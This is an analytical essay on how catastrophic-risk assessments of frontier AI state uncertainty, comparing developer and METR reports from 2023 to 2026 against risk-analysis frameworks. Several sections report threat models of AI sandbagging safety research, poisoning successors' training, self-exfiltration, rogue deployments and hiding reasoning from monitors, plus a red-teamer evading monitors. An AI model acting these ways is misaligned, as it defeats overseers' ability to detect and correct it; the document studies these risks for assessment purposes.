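# Distinguishing kinds of uncertainty in catastrophic-risk assessments of AI

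## What an uncertainty statement has to tell its reader

A catastrophic-risk assessment of an AI system is a written judgement about whether the system could contribute to harm on the largest scale, such as a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, and how likely that is. Frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models, write most of these assessments about their own products. The events they are judging have not happened, and their models change every few months and work in ways they only partly understand. Every such assessment is therefore uncertain, and readers learn little from being told so. Anyone who has to act on one needs to know where the uncertainty comes from, because more testing will reduce some of it but not the rest.

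The assessments draw on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. For example, evaluators might check whether a model can guide a person with no laboratory training through one step of growing a virus. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output, because the scores leave out how an attacker would behave, which target they would choose and what steps would lead to harm. A threat model supplies this information by describing a route from an AI system's abilities or behaviour to a specified serious harm, including the actors and conditions the route needs. Some writers use the term only for routes with a deliberate human adversary, but AI developers also apply it to harm that no person intends, such as sabotage by the model itself.

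Readers get the results from two kinds of document. A system card accompanies the release of one model and reports its test results and safeguards. A risk report appears periodically and gives the developer's argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that raise certain risks well above those in earlier reports. For each threat model, the company commits to analysing the risk that remains after its safeguards and explaining whether the benefits justify that risk.

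Several groups act on the result of an assessment. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints board members, normally hear of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems already pose. In some cases outside reviewers receive a nearly complete copy and publish their comments. Regulators also have an interest, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. Yet *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, cautions that risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Most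 readers cannot rerun the tests, so they depend on the report's wording.

### Risk as scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Before asking what "low" means, one has to settle what the word describes. The standard answer comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who broke the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer forms a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of them:

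R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

For an AI system, one triplet might consist of the scenario "a small group uses the model to make and release a known pathogen", a probability per year, and a number of deaths.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. By that definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equals the certainty of one death, but hardly anyone would treat the two alike. They wanted analysts to report both the probability and the consequence. An analyst can then rank the scenarios by severity and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst, to get a curve showing the chance of damage at or above each level. Calling the risk "low" may be accurate for one end of this curve but not the other.

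Critics of nuclear risk analysis had complained that any list of scenarios is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category for everything the analysts had not thought of, and asking what probability it deserves. They argued that analysts always have some evidence about this category, because if anything in it had already happened, they would have listed it. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on the length of the record. Reactor operators could count years of operation across many similar plants, whereas a frontier model may be in use for only a few months before its successor replaces it, so its uneventful history is much weaker evidence.

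They also distinguished two meanings of "probability". They called the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, a frequency, and used "probability" for a measure of a state of knowledge. They defined the scale with an imagined basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence one would have of drawing number 632 or lower, and the same scale can be used for an event that happens only once. A risk therefore depends on what the observer knows. In a case they recalled from Los Angeles, some people had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

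Asking how confident an analyst is in his own risk curve makes little sense unless he separates probability from frequency. Once he does, he can give each scenario a probability distribution over its frequency instead of a single probability. This produces a family of risk curves rather than one, and he can say, for example, that he is 90% confident that damage of a given size occurs no more often than once in 10,000 years.

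### Four readings of "the risk is low"

Suppose assessors examine the risk that people will get weapons advice past a model's safety filter by disguising their requests, and they report only that "the risk is low". They may have measured a frequency. Say they ran a million disguised requests through the filter, of the same kind and mix that it receives in use, and it missed 40. They then know the miss rate closely (0.004%), although they cannot tell which request will get through next. The economist Frank Knight observed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that a firm that knows the probabilities can spread its losses over many ventures and book them as a fixed cost. A decision-maker can treat the filter similarly, comparing the miss rate with what is tolerable and adding a second filter if it is too high, without measuring further. But Knight made an exception for decisions that put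 a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A catastrophe likewise cannot be budgeted for, even at a well-known rate, because there may be no later ventures over which to spread the loss.

Often the quantity exists but nobody knows it well. Imagine that 30 novices try a laboratory procedure with the model's help and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 9%, a trial of this size would still produce no successes about one time in seventeen. A decision-maker who is told only that the rate is "low" will probably think of something near zero. One who is also told that 9% cannot be excluded will ask whether a rate that high would change the decision. If it would, a larger trial is worth its cost, and the developer can restrict access until the results are in. If 9% would be tolerable, the money is better spent elsewhere. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that gives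 scientific advice on food risks, uses the same reasoning. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an estimated exposure of 10 and an estimated safe dose of 20, where the decision depends on whether the uncertainty is wide enough for the real exposure to exceed the real safe dose.

A threat model in which an AI system quietly corrupts the training of its successor is harder still to assess. There is no population of past cases to count, and experts disagree about what would lead a model to do it. If assessors cannot defend any probability, it is wrong to call the probability "low". Benford and colleagues require them to report that it is unknown, and to avoid terms such as "likely" or "unlikely" that a reader could take for a probability. The decision-maker then has no probability to compare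 with a threshold, but she can still choose sensibly by limiting the system's access, preferring reversible steps, and looking for a plan that works under each of the experts' competing accounts.

Risk analysts disagree about whether such cases exist. Kaplan and Garrick thought that a shortage of data is a reason to use probability rather than a reason to avoid it, because "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". EFSA comes close to this view. It holds that experts can in principle give a probability for any well-defined question on which they have some evidence, but accepts that they will sometimes be unable to. Both sides have a point. An assessor can nearly always name odds if pressed, but that does not settle whether anyone else should release or withhold a model on the basis of those odds.

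The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), issued by the US government in October 1975, is a well-known example of precise numbers based on weak evidence. The NRC, the country's nuclear regulator, describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. According to the NRC's history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), some officials had hoped to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other natural and man-made disasters. The team greatly improved the available methods in three years, but it had limited data on an accident that had never happened. It still presented very low accident probabilities in its executive summary, with more confidence than the calculations could support. Critics attacked the figures so hard that in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. By the NRC's account, Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations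 "indefensible".

An AI developer could repeat the mistake at much lower cost. If three colleagues spend an afternoon guessing the inputs to a model and get an annual probability of 0.3%, the figure looks the same as one based on decades of records. A decision-maker who knows where it came from will disregard its apparent precision, ask how much the result changes when the guesses change, and get an independent review before comparing it with any limit.

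### The names of the kinds

Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation that the chosen model treats as chance, and more knowledge does not reduce it within that model. One example is which disguised request will get past the filter next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so better evidence could in principle reduce it, as a larger trial would for the novices' success rate. Research does not always reduce it, however, because it can also reveal problems that nobody had considered. Kaplan and Garrick made much the same distinction without using either term, after the Lewis committee had criticised the reactor study mainly over the uncertainty of its risk curves. EFSA's documents mostly use "variability" and "uncertainty" instead. Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic. They point to the short historical record, outside researchers'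 lack of access to the models, and a training process that leaves developers without a blueprint of what they have built. Keeping the two kinds separate in a calculation poses technical difficulties of its own.

Deep uncertainty means that assessors cannot define the outcomes, agree on a model or defend probabilities. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) treat its extreme form, which they call ignorance, as a separate category because many standard methods assume that the analyst can formalize at least some partial knowledge. Knightian uncertainty is a related but older and narrower idea, which covers uncertainty with no measurable probability. In 1921, Knight proposed using "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. His terms never replaced ordinary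 usage, and developers today seldom use "risk" in his sense.

The quality of the data, methods and judgements behind a statement is separate from the statement's content. Two assessors can give the same range, one from careful experiments and the other from a hunch. Better evidence also does not guarantee a narrower range. Benford and colleagues note that two studies with evidence of equal amount and quality can still yield different confidence intervals. In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz published NUSAP, a notation for recording evidence quality that attaches to each number a rating of how people produced it. EFSA's 2018 documents include NUSAP among the available methods.

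### Who describes the uncertainty and who decides

Under EFSA's approach, assessors describe the range of possible answers, how likely those answers are, and what they could not quantify. Decision-makers choose how to respond to the uncertainty, including how much certainty they require before they act. Benford and colleagues justify this split by expertise. Describing what science can and cannot show takes scientific knowledge, whereas the decision also involves economics, law and society's values, on which a toxicologist has no special authority. The two groups still have to talk, above all to agree on the question at the start.

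This is why EFSA warns against words such as "negligible". Unless it is defined, the word implies both that the probability is small and that it is acceptable, and only the first judgement is the assessor's to make. "Low" easily does the same. Kaplan and Garrick went further and argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts a risk only for its benefits, and only when the same benefits are not available at less risk.

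In AI, the same company usually both assesses the risk and decides whether to accept it. At Anthropic, experts assess and executives decide, but the public risk report contains both the assessment and the company's conclusion that the benefits justify the risk. Touzet and colleagues suggest separating these roles further, with developers building the risk models, independent experts auditing them, and regulators comparing the results with limits set in advance. Regulators can't apply such a limit to a risk described only as "low", because the word might mean one chance in a thousand in one report and one in a million in the next.

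When decision-makers cannot say in advance how much certainty they need, Benford and colleagues suggest that assessors report results at several levels of certainty, such as 90%, 95% and 99% intervals. A chief executive, a trustee and a regulator with different tolerances for uncertainty could then use the same report.

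## How frontier AI documents have stated uncertainty, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers have mostly stated their conclusions about catastrophic risk in one of two ways. Some report whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a described level of skill. Others give the risk a verbal label, such as "very low". Developers began using thresholds in 2023, and OpenAI still relies on them, while Anthropic began adding risk labels in 2025. The two forms leave different uncertainties, because knowing that a model can do something dangerous does not establish how likely harm is to follow.

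### Capability thresholds, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, predates the developers' safety frameworks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and acquire resources without help. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at this in preliminary trials, but that the testers had not fine-tuned the model for the task or worked with the final version. OpenAI did not say how likely these limitations were to have hidden a real ability.

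In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model could reach the third level by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, but the policy did not quantify "substantially". It made some allowance for ignorance by requiring new tests each time effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold.

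OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued in draft that December, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before and after safeguards. OpenAI called these ratings risk levels, but they mostly described abilities. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o "medium" overall because of a borderline result on how persuasive the model's writing was. Someone who saw only the overall rating could have taken it to mean a moderate chance of catastrophe. The 2025 revision of the framework removed much of this confusion by using the terms "High capability" and "Critical capability".

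Google DeepMind had no comparable framework in 2023. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 introduced critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also planned early-warning tests to raise an alert before a model reached one of these levels. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels but had crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety margin in case tests understate what a model can do, but it does not quantify the probability that the model has already reached the critical level.

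Thresholds are hard to apply when the evidence is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third-level safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 on similar grounds. "Cannot rule out" is a valid reason for caution, but it doesn't tell readers whether the chance is 1% or 60%.

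### Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025

In October 2025, Anthropic published a conclusion about the risk itself, as a trial run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and what the company calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded threats driven by people's deliberate misuse. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible". They called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a level fixed beforehand.

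In the report itself, Anthropic (2025) worded the conclusion in several other ways. It calls the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" in the summary and "very low but not negligible" in the introduction, where it also argues that the models "do not pose a significant risk". A careful reader might almost ignore a risk that is "not fully negligible" but pay attention to one that is "not negligible", though Anthropic probably intended no difference. EFSA's objection to the word "negligible" applies to all of these versions.

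The company also explained that it gave no number because its staff did not think they understood the routes to harm well enough to "reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate". This is more useful than giving no reason, but it only rules out a figure that is both precise and agreed. The staff could still have published an upper limit they all accepted, or the spread of their individual estimates.

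Anthropic stated its confidence separately from the level of risk, which many risk statements do not do. It was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected, and "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment. It is unclear whether "reasonably" is stronger than "moderately". It could be, because the overall conclusion also depended on monitoring, security and experience with earlier models, so it might hold even if one of its grounds failed. Even so, Anthropic warned that substantially weakening any one of them could substantially raise the risk.

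Anthropic acknowledged gaps in the report's evidence. For each of three main claims about the model, it asked whether deliberate deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. It was not highly confident that its sabotage tests had shown the model's full ability, and thought that further prompt engineering might noticeably improve the scores. Of the nine routes to harm it examined, it was least able to rule out one in which the model leaks proprietary information to hurt its developer. It considered this route the furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

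METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers' risk assessments, had access to unpublished evidence for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The review rates each major claim for analytical rigour and for adequacy of information, using grades that METR defined. "Non-critical", for example, means that METR found at least one significant issue but did not believe that it significantly affected the key conclusion. METR gave this grade on both counts to the claim that Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk, and agreed with the claim.

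METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might not need to write out simple thoughts about misaligned goals, in which case monitors reading its reasoning would not find them. For this reason, METR said, some of Anthropic's conclusions about the model's tendencies and about monitoring "may be overconfident". The point "slightly reduced" METR's confidence in the overall conclusion but did not change that conclusion. METR also asked Anthropic to specify which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they proved wrong.

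Even this careful review uses the labels loosely. METR agreed in its executive summary that the risk was "low", and some pages later that it was "very low". If the terms had stood for ranges, METR would have needed to correct one of these statements.

### One label for two models, February and April 2026

Anthropic published its next report of this kind in February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6. The company had committed to writing one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, partly to avoid relying on difficult judgements about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. The *Sabotage Risk Report* again describes the overall risk as "very low but not negligible".

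Anthropic's analysis is more informative than the label. The company divided the threat into eight pathways and estimated how often the model would have to misbehave in each, and how complex its actions would have to be. It then graded the factors that reduce the risk as strong, moderate or weak. One pathway is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does poor work on safety research. Each act would be simple, so a model might need no visible reasoning to carry it out, and Anthropic rated monitoring as a weak protection. But the model would have to do this very often to cause a catastrophe, and the company had seen no sign of goals that would produce such a pattern, so it rated the model's apparent lack of inclination as a strong protection. Its assessment of this pathway therefore depends more on evidence about the model's inclinations than on monitoring.

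Anthropic also distinguished "coherent" misaligned goals, which a model would pursue across many situations, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. It put the chance that Opus 4.6 had coherent dangerous goals as "very low" and called its case against context-dependent misalignment somewhat weaker. This distinction is close to the one between ignorance and chance, although Anthropic did not present it that way. Opus 4.6 either has a persistent hidden goal or does not, so any probability assigned to that goal describes what the assessors know. Misbehaviour triggered by unusual prompts has a rate across many uses, which assessors could in principle estimate by sampling.

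In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at hacking that the company offered it only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Unlike the earlier labels, this rating includes the direction of change, but not its size. Because "very low" has no stated upper limit, the risk could keep rising from model to model under the same label.

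Anthropic's own grades help show where the case weakened between February and April. The two reports share six pathways. On three of them (diffuse sandbagging, poisoning the training data of later models, and setting up an unauthorised copy of the model inside the company), the grade for the model's lack of inclination fell by one step. The grade for internal monitoring against a model copying itself to an outside server fell from moderate to weak. One related grade, for Anthropic's practice of not relying on the model unchecked in safety research, rose from weak to moderate. The two headlines show none of these changes.

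The headline findings also differ in scope. The February report covers catastrophic outcomes and includes innocent mistakes by the model in high-stakes settings. In April, Anthropic assessed "significantly harmful outcomes" and excluded "honest mistakes". It also dropped the pathways that run through other AI developers and governments, because the model was not on general release. The claim that risk is "higher than for previous models" may well be true, but it compares assessments that cover different outcomes and pathways.

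The April update has a clearer structure than its predecessors. Anthropic reasoned that a model must attempt a harmful action and also succeed, and it assessed these two steps separately. Its pathways end in dangerous situations and not in catastrophes, so a third step remains:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × P(harm | success)

Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the pathways. If, for illustration, that means 80%, the chance of an attempt is 20%. If safeguards stop 90% of attempts and 1% of successful attempts lead to serious harm, the risk of serious harm is 0.02%. If safeguards stop only 50% of attempts and 10% of successful attempts lead to serious harm, the risk is 1%, which is fifty times larger. A reader can't tell from the words "moderate", "weak" and "very low" which calculation is nearer to Anthropic's view.

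The update does better than the earlier reports at listing what the assessors might have missed. Anthropic found no unknown dangerous tendencies and gave three possible explanations: the model has none, it has some and hid them, or it has some that the tests did not bring out. It judged the first "significantly more likely" than the other two together, but accepted that no assessment can cover every situation in which people will use a model. Backdoors, meaning bad behaviour that someone planted in the training data to appear only on a narrow trigger, would be especially hard to catch.

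There are also measured frequencies. Automated monitoring found the model being dishonest about working around an obstacle, or trying to make this harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs. This figure covers only behaviour that the monitor can recognise, and Anthropic says much of the remaining doubt is about how likely the unrecognised kinds are.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model states its conclusion for each threat in varying forms. The company rated catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons "low (with substantial uncertainty)", and said this would hold even if the model were on general release. The parenthesis could mean that the experts' estimates cover a wide range, that the experts disagree with each other, or that the tests are poor. On automated AI research,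 Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, but held this "with less confidence than for any prior model". This statement is useful because it concerns a defined event and shows that the evidence has become less decisive, but it would be more useful if it included the level of confidence for earlier models.

Anthropic also published company-wide risk reports in February and August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

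### METR's bound on rogue deployments, May 2026

METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Unlike the developers' documents, it covers several companies and examines the models they were using internally, whether or not those models were publicly available. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for supporters, describes METR's access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information on how the companies used them.

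METR defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It found that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal one. It also found that they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

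METR describes this as a statement that bounds the risk. It bounds how large and durable a rogue deployment could be, but not how likely one is, and "plausibly" does not supply a probability either. The claims are still easier to test than "very low" because they specify what the agents could not do and against what opposition. If a large rogue deployment had survived a company's active search for it, METR would have been wrong, whereas it is hard to say what single event would refute "very low".

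METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to judge models' ability, and collected real incidents of misbehaviour to judge their inclination. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. One researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can with a model that has to reason in text. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard. The argument depends on models continuing to need readable reasoning for difficult tasks, so it could weaken quickly.

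### OpenAI's Critical threshold, September 2026

OpenAI first judged that its model GPT-6 Astra "might reach" the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. After further tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that it "now believe[s] Astra meets" the threshold. The uncertainty was epistemic, and OpenAI let readers see its view change as the evidence came in.

In the same announcement, OpenAI also defined the Critical label. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal. "Many" and "well-defended" leave some room for argument, but outside experts could at least debate the same claim. The definition does not cover the chance that somebody will use the ability to cause a catastrophe,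 or that the model will do so unprompted after OpenAI has added its safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains far more statistics than Anthropic's headline conclusions do. It gives 95% confidence intervals for a test of the model's resistance to known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. In another test, which hid malicious instructions in outside material, the model's average rate of resisting them rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. But if each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who tried 300 times would have about a 47% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI addresses repeated attempts in a separate test, which the model passes only if it resists every one of a set number of attempts.

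A 95% interval of this sort covers the chance variation in a limited sample of test prompts, but not the possibility that real attackers will think of something those prompts lack. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by drawing half of the jailbreak prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training. It also cautioned that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests do not represent those in ordinary use.

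Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limitations of its alignment results. It now stated that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider the results together with the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the model's awareness of being tested. This is a sensible warning about ignorance, but a busy reader may miss it, because OpenAI's much shorter *Safety overview* (2026) presents the favourable alignment results without it.

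OpenAI has acknowledged that a fuller argument about risk is still to come. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### What the EU Code accepts

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but does not require numbers. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and signatories may express it as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate form. The Code's examples range from a single word such as "moderate" to a matrix with percentage ranges and damages in euros.

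A rating of "very low" can therefore meet the Code's format requirements. A capability threshold alone fits them less well because it expresses neither probability nor severity. However, the Code allows signatories to use capabilities to define the tiers by which they decide whether a risk is acceptable, provided the tiers are measurable. It also requires a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that tests have failed to bring out a model's full abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code.

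### The record compared

The table shows how the main assessments since October 2025 handle each point. "None" in the probability column means that the headline conclusion about harm has no stated probability, though several of the documents contain numerical test results.

| Assessment | Conclusion | Probability of harm | Stated confidence | Definition of the label | Unknowns listed | Chance and ignorance |
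|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pilot report, October 2025 | "very low, but not completely negligible" | None, with a reason | "moderately" and "reasonably" confident | None with the label | Yes, for each main claim | Not separate |
| METR, review of the pilot, October 2025 | Agrees that risk is "low" | None | "slightly reduced" by one disagreement | For evidence grades, not for risk | Yes, graded by severity | Not separate |
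| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, February 2026 | "very low but not negligible" | None | Grades for each protective factor | None with the label | Yes, by pathway | Partly: persistent goals apart from rare triggers |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview update, April 2026 | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | None | "moderate", and lower than before | None for likelihood | Yes, including undetected tendencies | Partly: observed rates apart from undetected tendencies |
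| Anthropic, Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | One per threat, from "very low" to "low (with substantial uncertainty)" | None | Lower than for any prior model on automated research | None with the labels | Briefly | Not separate |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Agents "plausibly" able to start a small rogue deployment, unable to hide a large one | None | None in the summary | For the event, not for "plausibly" | Some, with an outlook | Not separate |
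| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card, September 2026 | "Critical" cybersecurity capability | None in the overview | Belief that the threshold is met | Yes, for capability | Yes, as limits of tests | Intervals for test results only |

The headlines in the table give no probability of harm, and the risk labels have no numerical ranges. The numbers mostly describe things people can count, such as refused prompts or flagged outputs. This can mislead, because the best-measured part of a risk may not be the most important. A dishonesty rate of 0.0002% looks reassuring beside a risk label of "very low", even though the two describe different things.

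OpenAI defines its labels and reports sampling error better than Anthropic does. Anthropic does more to assess how much risk remains once safeguards are in place, which is what a decision-maker would ask. It is also better at stating its confidence and listing ways its conclusion could be wrong. METR has the clearest grades for evidence and the most testable conclusions. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are a practical way to leave room for error, but they share the main limitation of OpenAI's levels, which is that they describe only what a model can do.

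Some of these gaps will be hard to close. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates problems that stem from a lack of scientific consensus from those where AI practice departs from established risk management, or where developers have not implemented what experts agree on. Estimating the probability that a model hides its goals is a problem of the first kind, but a company can decide what it means by "very low" without any new experiment. Anthropic has already done something similar for magnitude in a footnote to the Mythos Preview update, which gives a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of major harm. An equally short footnote could have given the range for "very low".

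## Fixing the question and listing what is uncertain

A numerical range for "very low" helps only if readers know which event it applies to. An uncertainty record therefore starts with the question of interest, which states precisely what every later probability is about. Assessors can then list what they are unsure of, since the list depends on that question.

### Wording the question

Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, call a question well-defined if someone could, in principle, settle it so that all the assessors would agree on the answer. A practical check is to describe a study that would settle it, even an infeasible one. They also advise going through the draft question word by word and replacing terms that are ambiguous, such as "high", or that imply a decision about acceptability, such as "safe".

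The claim "the model provides meaningful uplift to attackers" fails this check almost everywhere. ("Uplift" means what a model adds to what people could already do.)

| Element | What the claim leaves open | One way to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A bored teenager or a military unit | Criminal groups of up to ten people without state support |
| Comparison | Uplift over what | The same groups with search engines and the AI models already public on 1 January 2027 |
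| Outcome | Time saved, attacks completed or damage done | Direct losses to companies from network break-ins |
| Threshold | How much is "meaningful" | At least $1 billion more |
| Period | Any | The calendar year 2027 |

The rewritten question is whether, if the developer offers the model to the public throughout 2027 with its present safeguards, such groups will cause at least $1 billion more in losses that year than they would have without the model. Nobody can observe 2027 both with and without the model, but it is clear that comparing the two would give the answer.

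Each choice in the table matters. "Small criminal group" is still a vague description of the actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists six attributes of an actor: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The choice of baseline can also change the answer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability, which measures help to novices against the "baseline of tools available in 2021". Uplift accumulates from one model to the next when measured against that fixed baseline. If the baseline were instead the best model already on the market, each new release might add only a little, and the assessment would miss a steady rise in danger. Baselines are also hard to measure. Experts consulted by the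 Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) attributed this difficulty to variable biological data and the importance of hands-on laboratory skill.

The question above is precise, but it adds up a year's losses, so many small incidents could push the total past $1 billion without any catastrophe. In Anterola and colleagues' estimate of extra harm per year, about 73% of the total comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and other common attacks, most of them small. California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts $1 billion in damage as catastrophic when it comes from a single incident. An assessor concerned with catastrophe should ask about the chance of at least one incident above that size.

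### Why a probability cannot repair a vague question

Suppose two experts read the same evidence, and one puts the probability of "meaningful uplift" at 80% and the other at 10%. The first means that the model would save a novice a few days on one step of an attack. The second means that it would double the number of successful attacks. If asked about each outcome separately, both experts might answer 80% for the time saved and 10% for the doubling. If so, they don't disagree about the model, and the average of their original figures, 45%, is not the probability of either outcome. Two experts can also both answer 30% and appear to agree only because they interpreted the phrase differently.

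Kutej and Rass classify this sort of ambiguity as epistemic uncertainty. It is unusual because a few hours of redrafting might remove most of it, while more testing of the model will not reduce it.

Anthropic had this problem in April 2026 with its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. As Anterola and colleagues recount, the company conceded in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. It also accepted that "many models already" gave significant help under a literal reading of the upper threshold, which covers novel weapons, but said that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. A month later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reworded the upper threshold to cover models that could functionally substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. It called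 this a clarification, but a model that falls short of the new wording may have met the old one, so readers cannot treat the verdicts before and after the change as one series.

Vague claims are also hard to check afterwards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that "significantly" is difficult to falsify, whereas a predicted tenfold rise in damage should show up in the next year's figures. But the conclusion need not be a number. Under EFSA's *Uncertainty Analysis Guidance*, assessors can treat any well-defined qualitative conclusion as the answer to a yes/no question and give a probability for that answer.

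### Location, level and nature

The second step is to list what is uncertain. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) provides a widely applicable scheme from policy analysis that describes each uncertainty by its location, level and nature. In this scheme, a "model" is the analyst's simplified picture of the world, which may be no more than boxes and arrows. In an AI assessment, that is the threat model, not the AI system.

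The location of an uncertainty is where it enters the assessment. One location is the context, which is how the analysts framed the problem and what they left out. For example, they may have considered only human attackers when the AI system might also act on its own. Another is the model structure, which is the steps the analysts included and how they connected them. Software errors in the calculation form a related technical category. Inputs describe the starting situation and the outside forces acting on it, such as the number of criminal groups. Parameters are the values the analysts hold fixed within the model, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. Uncertainty from all these locations accumulates in the output, which is the estimate the decision-maker sees.

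Level is how much the assessors know, on a scale from complete certainty to total ignorance. With statistical uncertainty, they can describe the possibilities adequately in statistical terms. With scenario uncertainty, they can list plausible outcomes but cannot say how probable each one is. With recognised ignorance, they know that they don't understand the mechanism, and even their scenarios have a weak basis. Scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance are both kinds of deep uncertainty. Total ignorance covers what nobody has thought of, so it has no column in the "uncertainty matrix", the table that Walker and colleagues suggest filling in.

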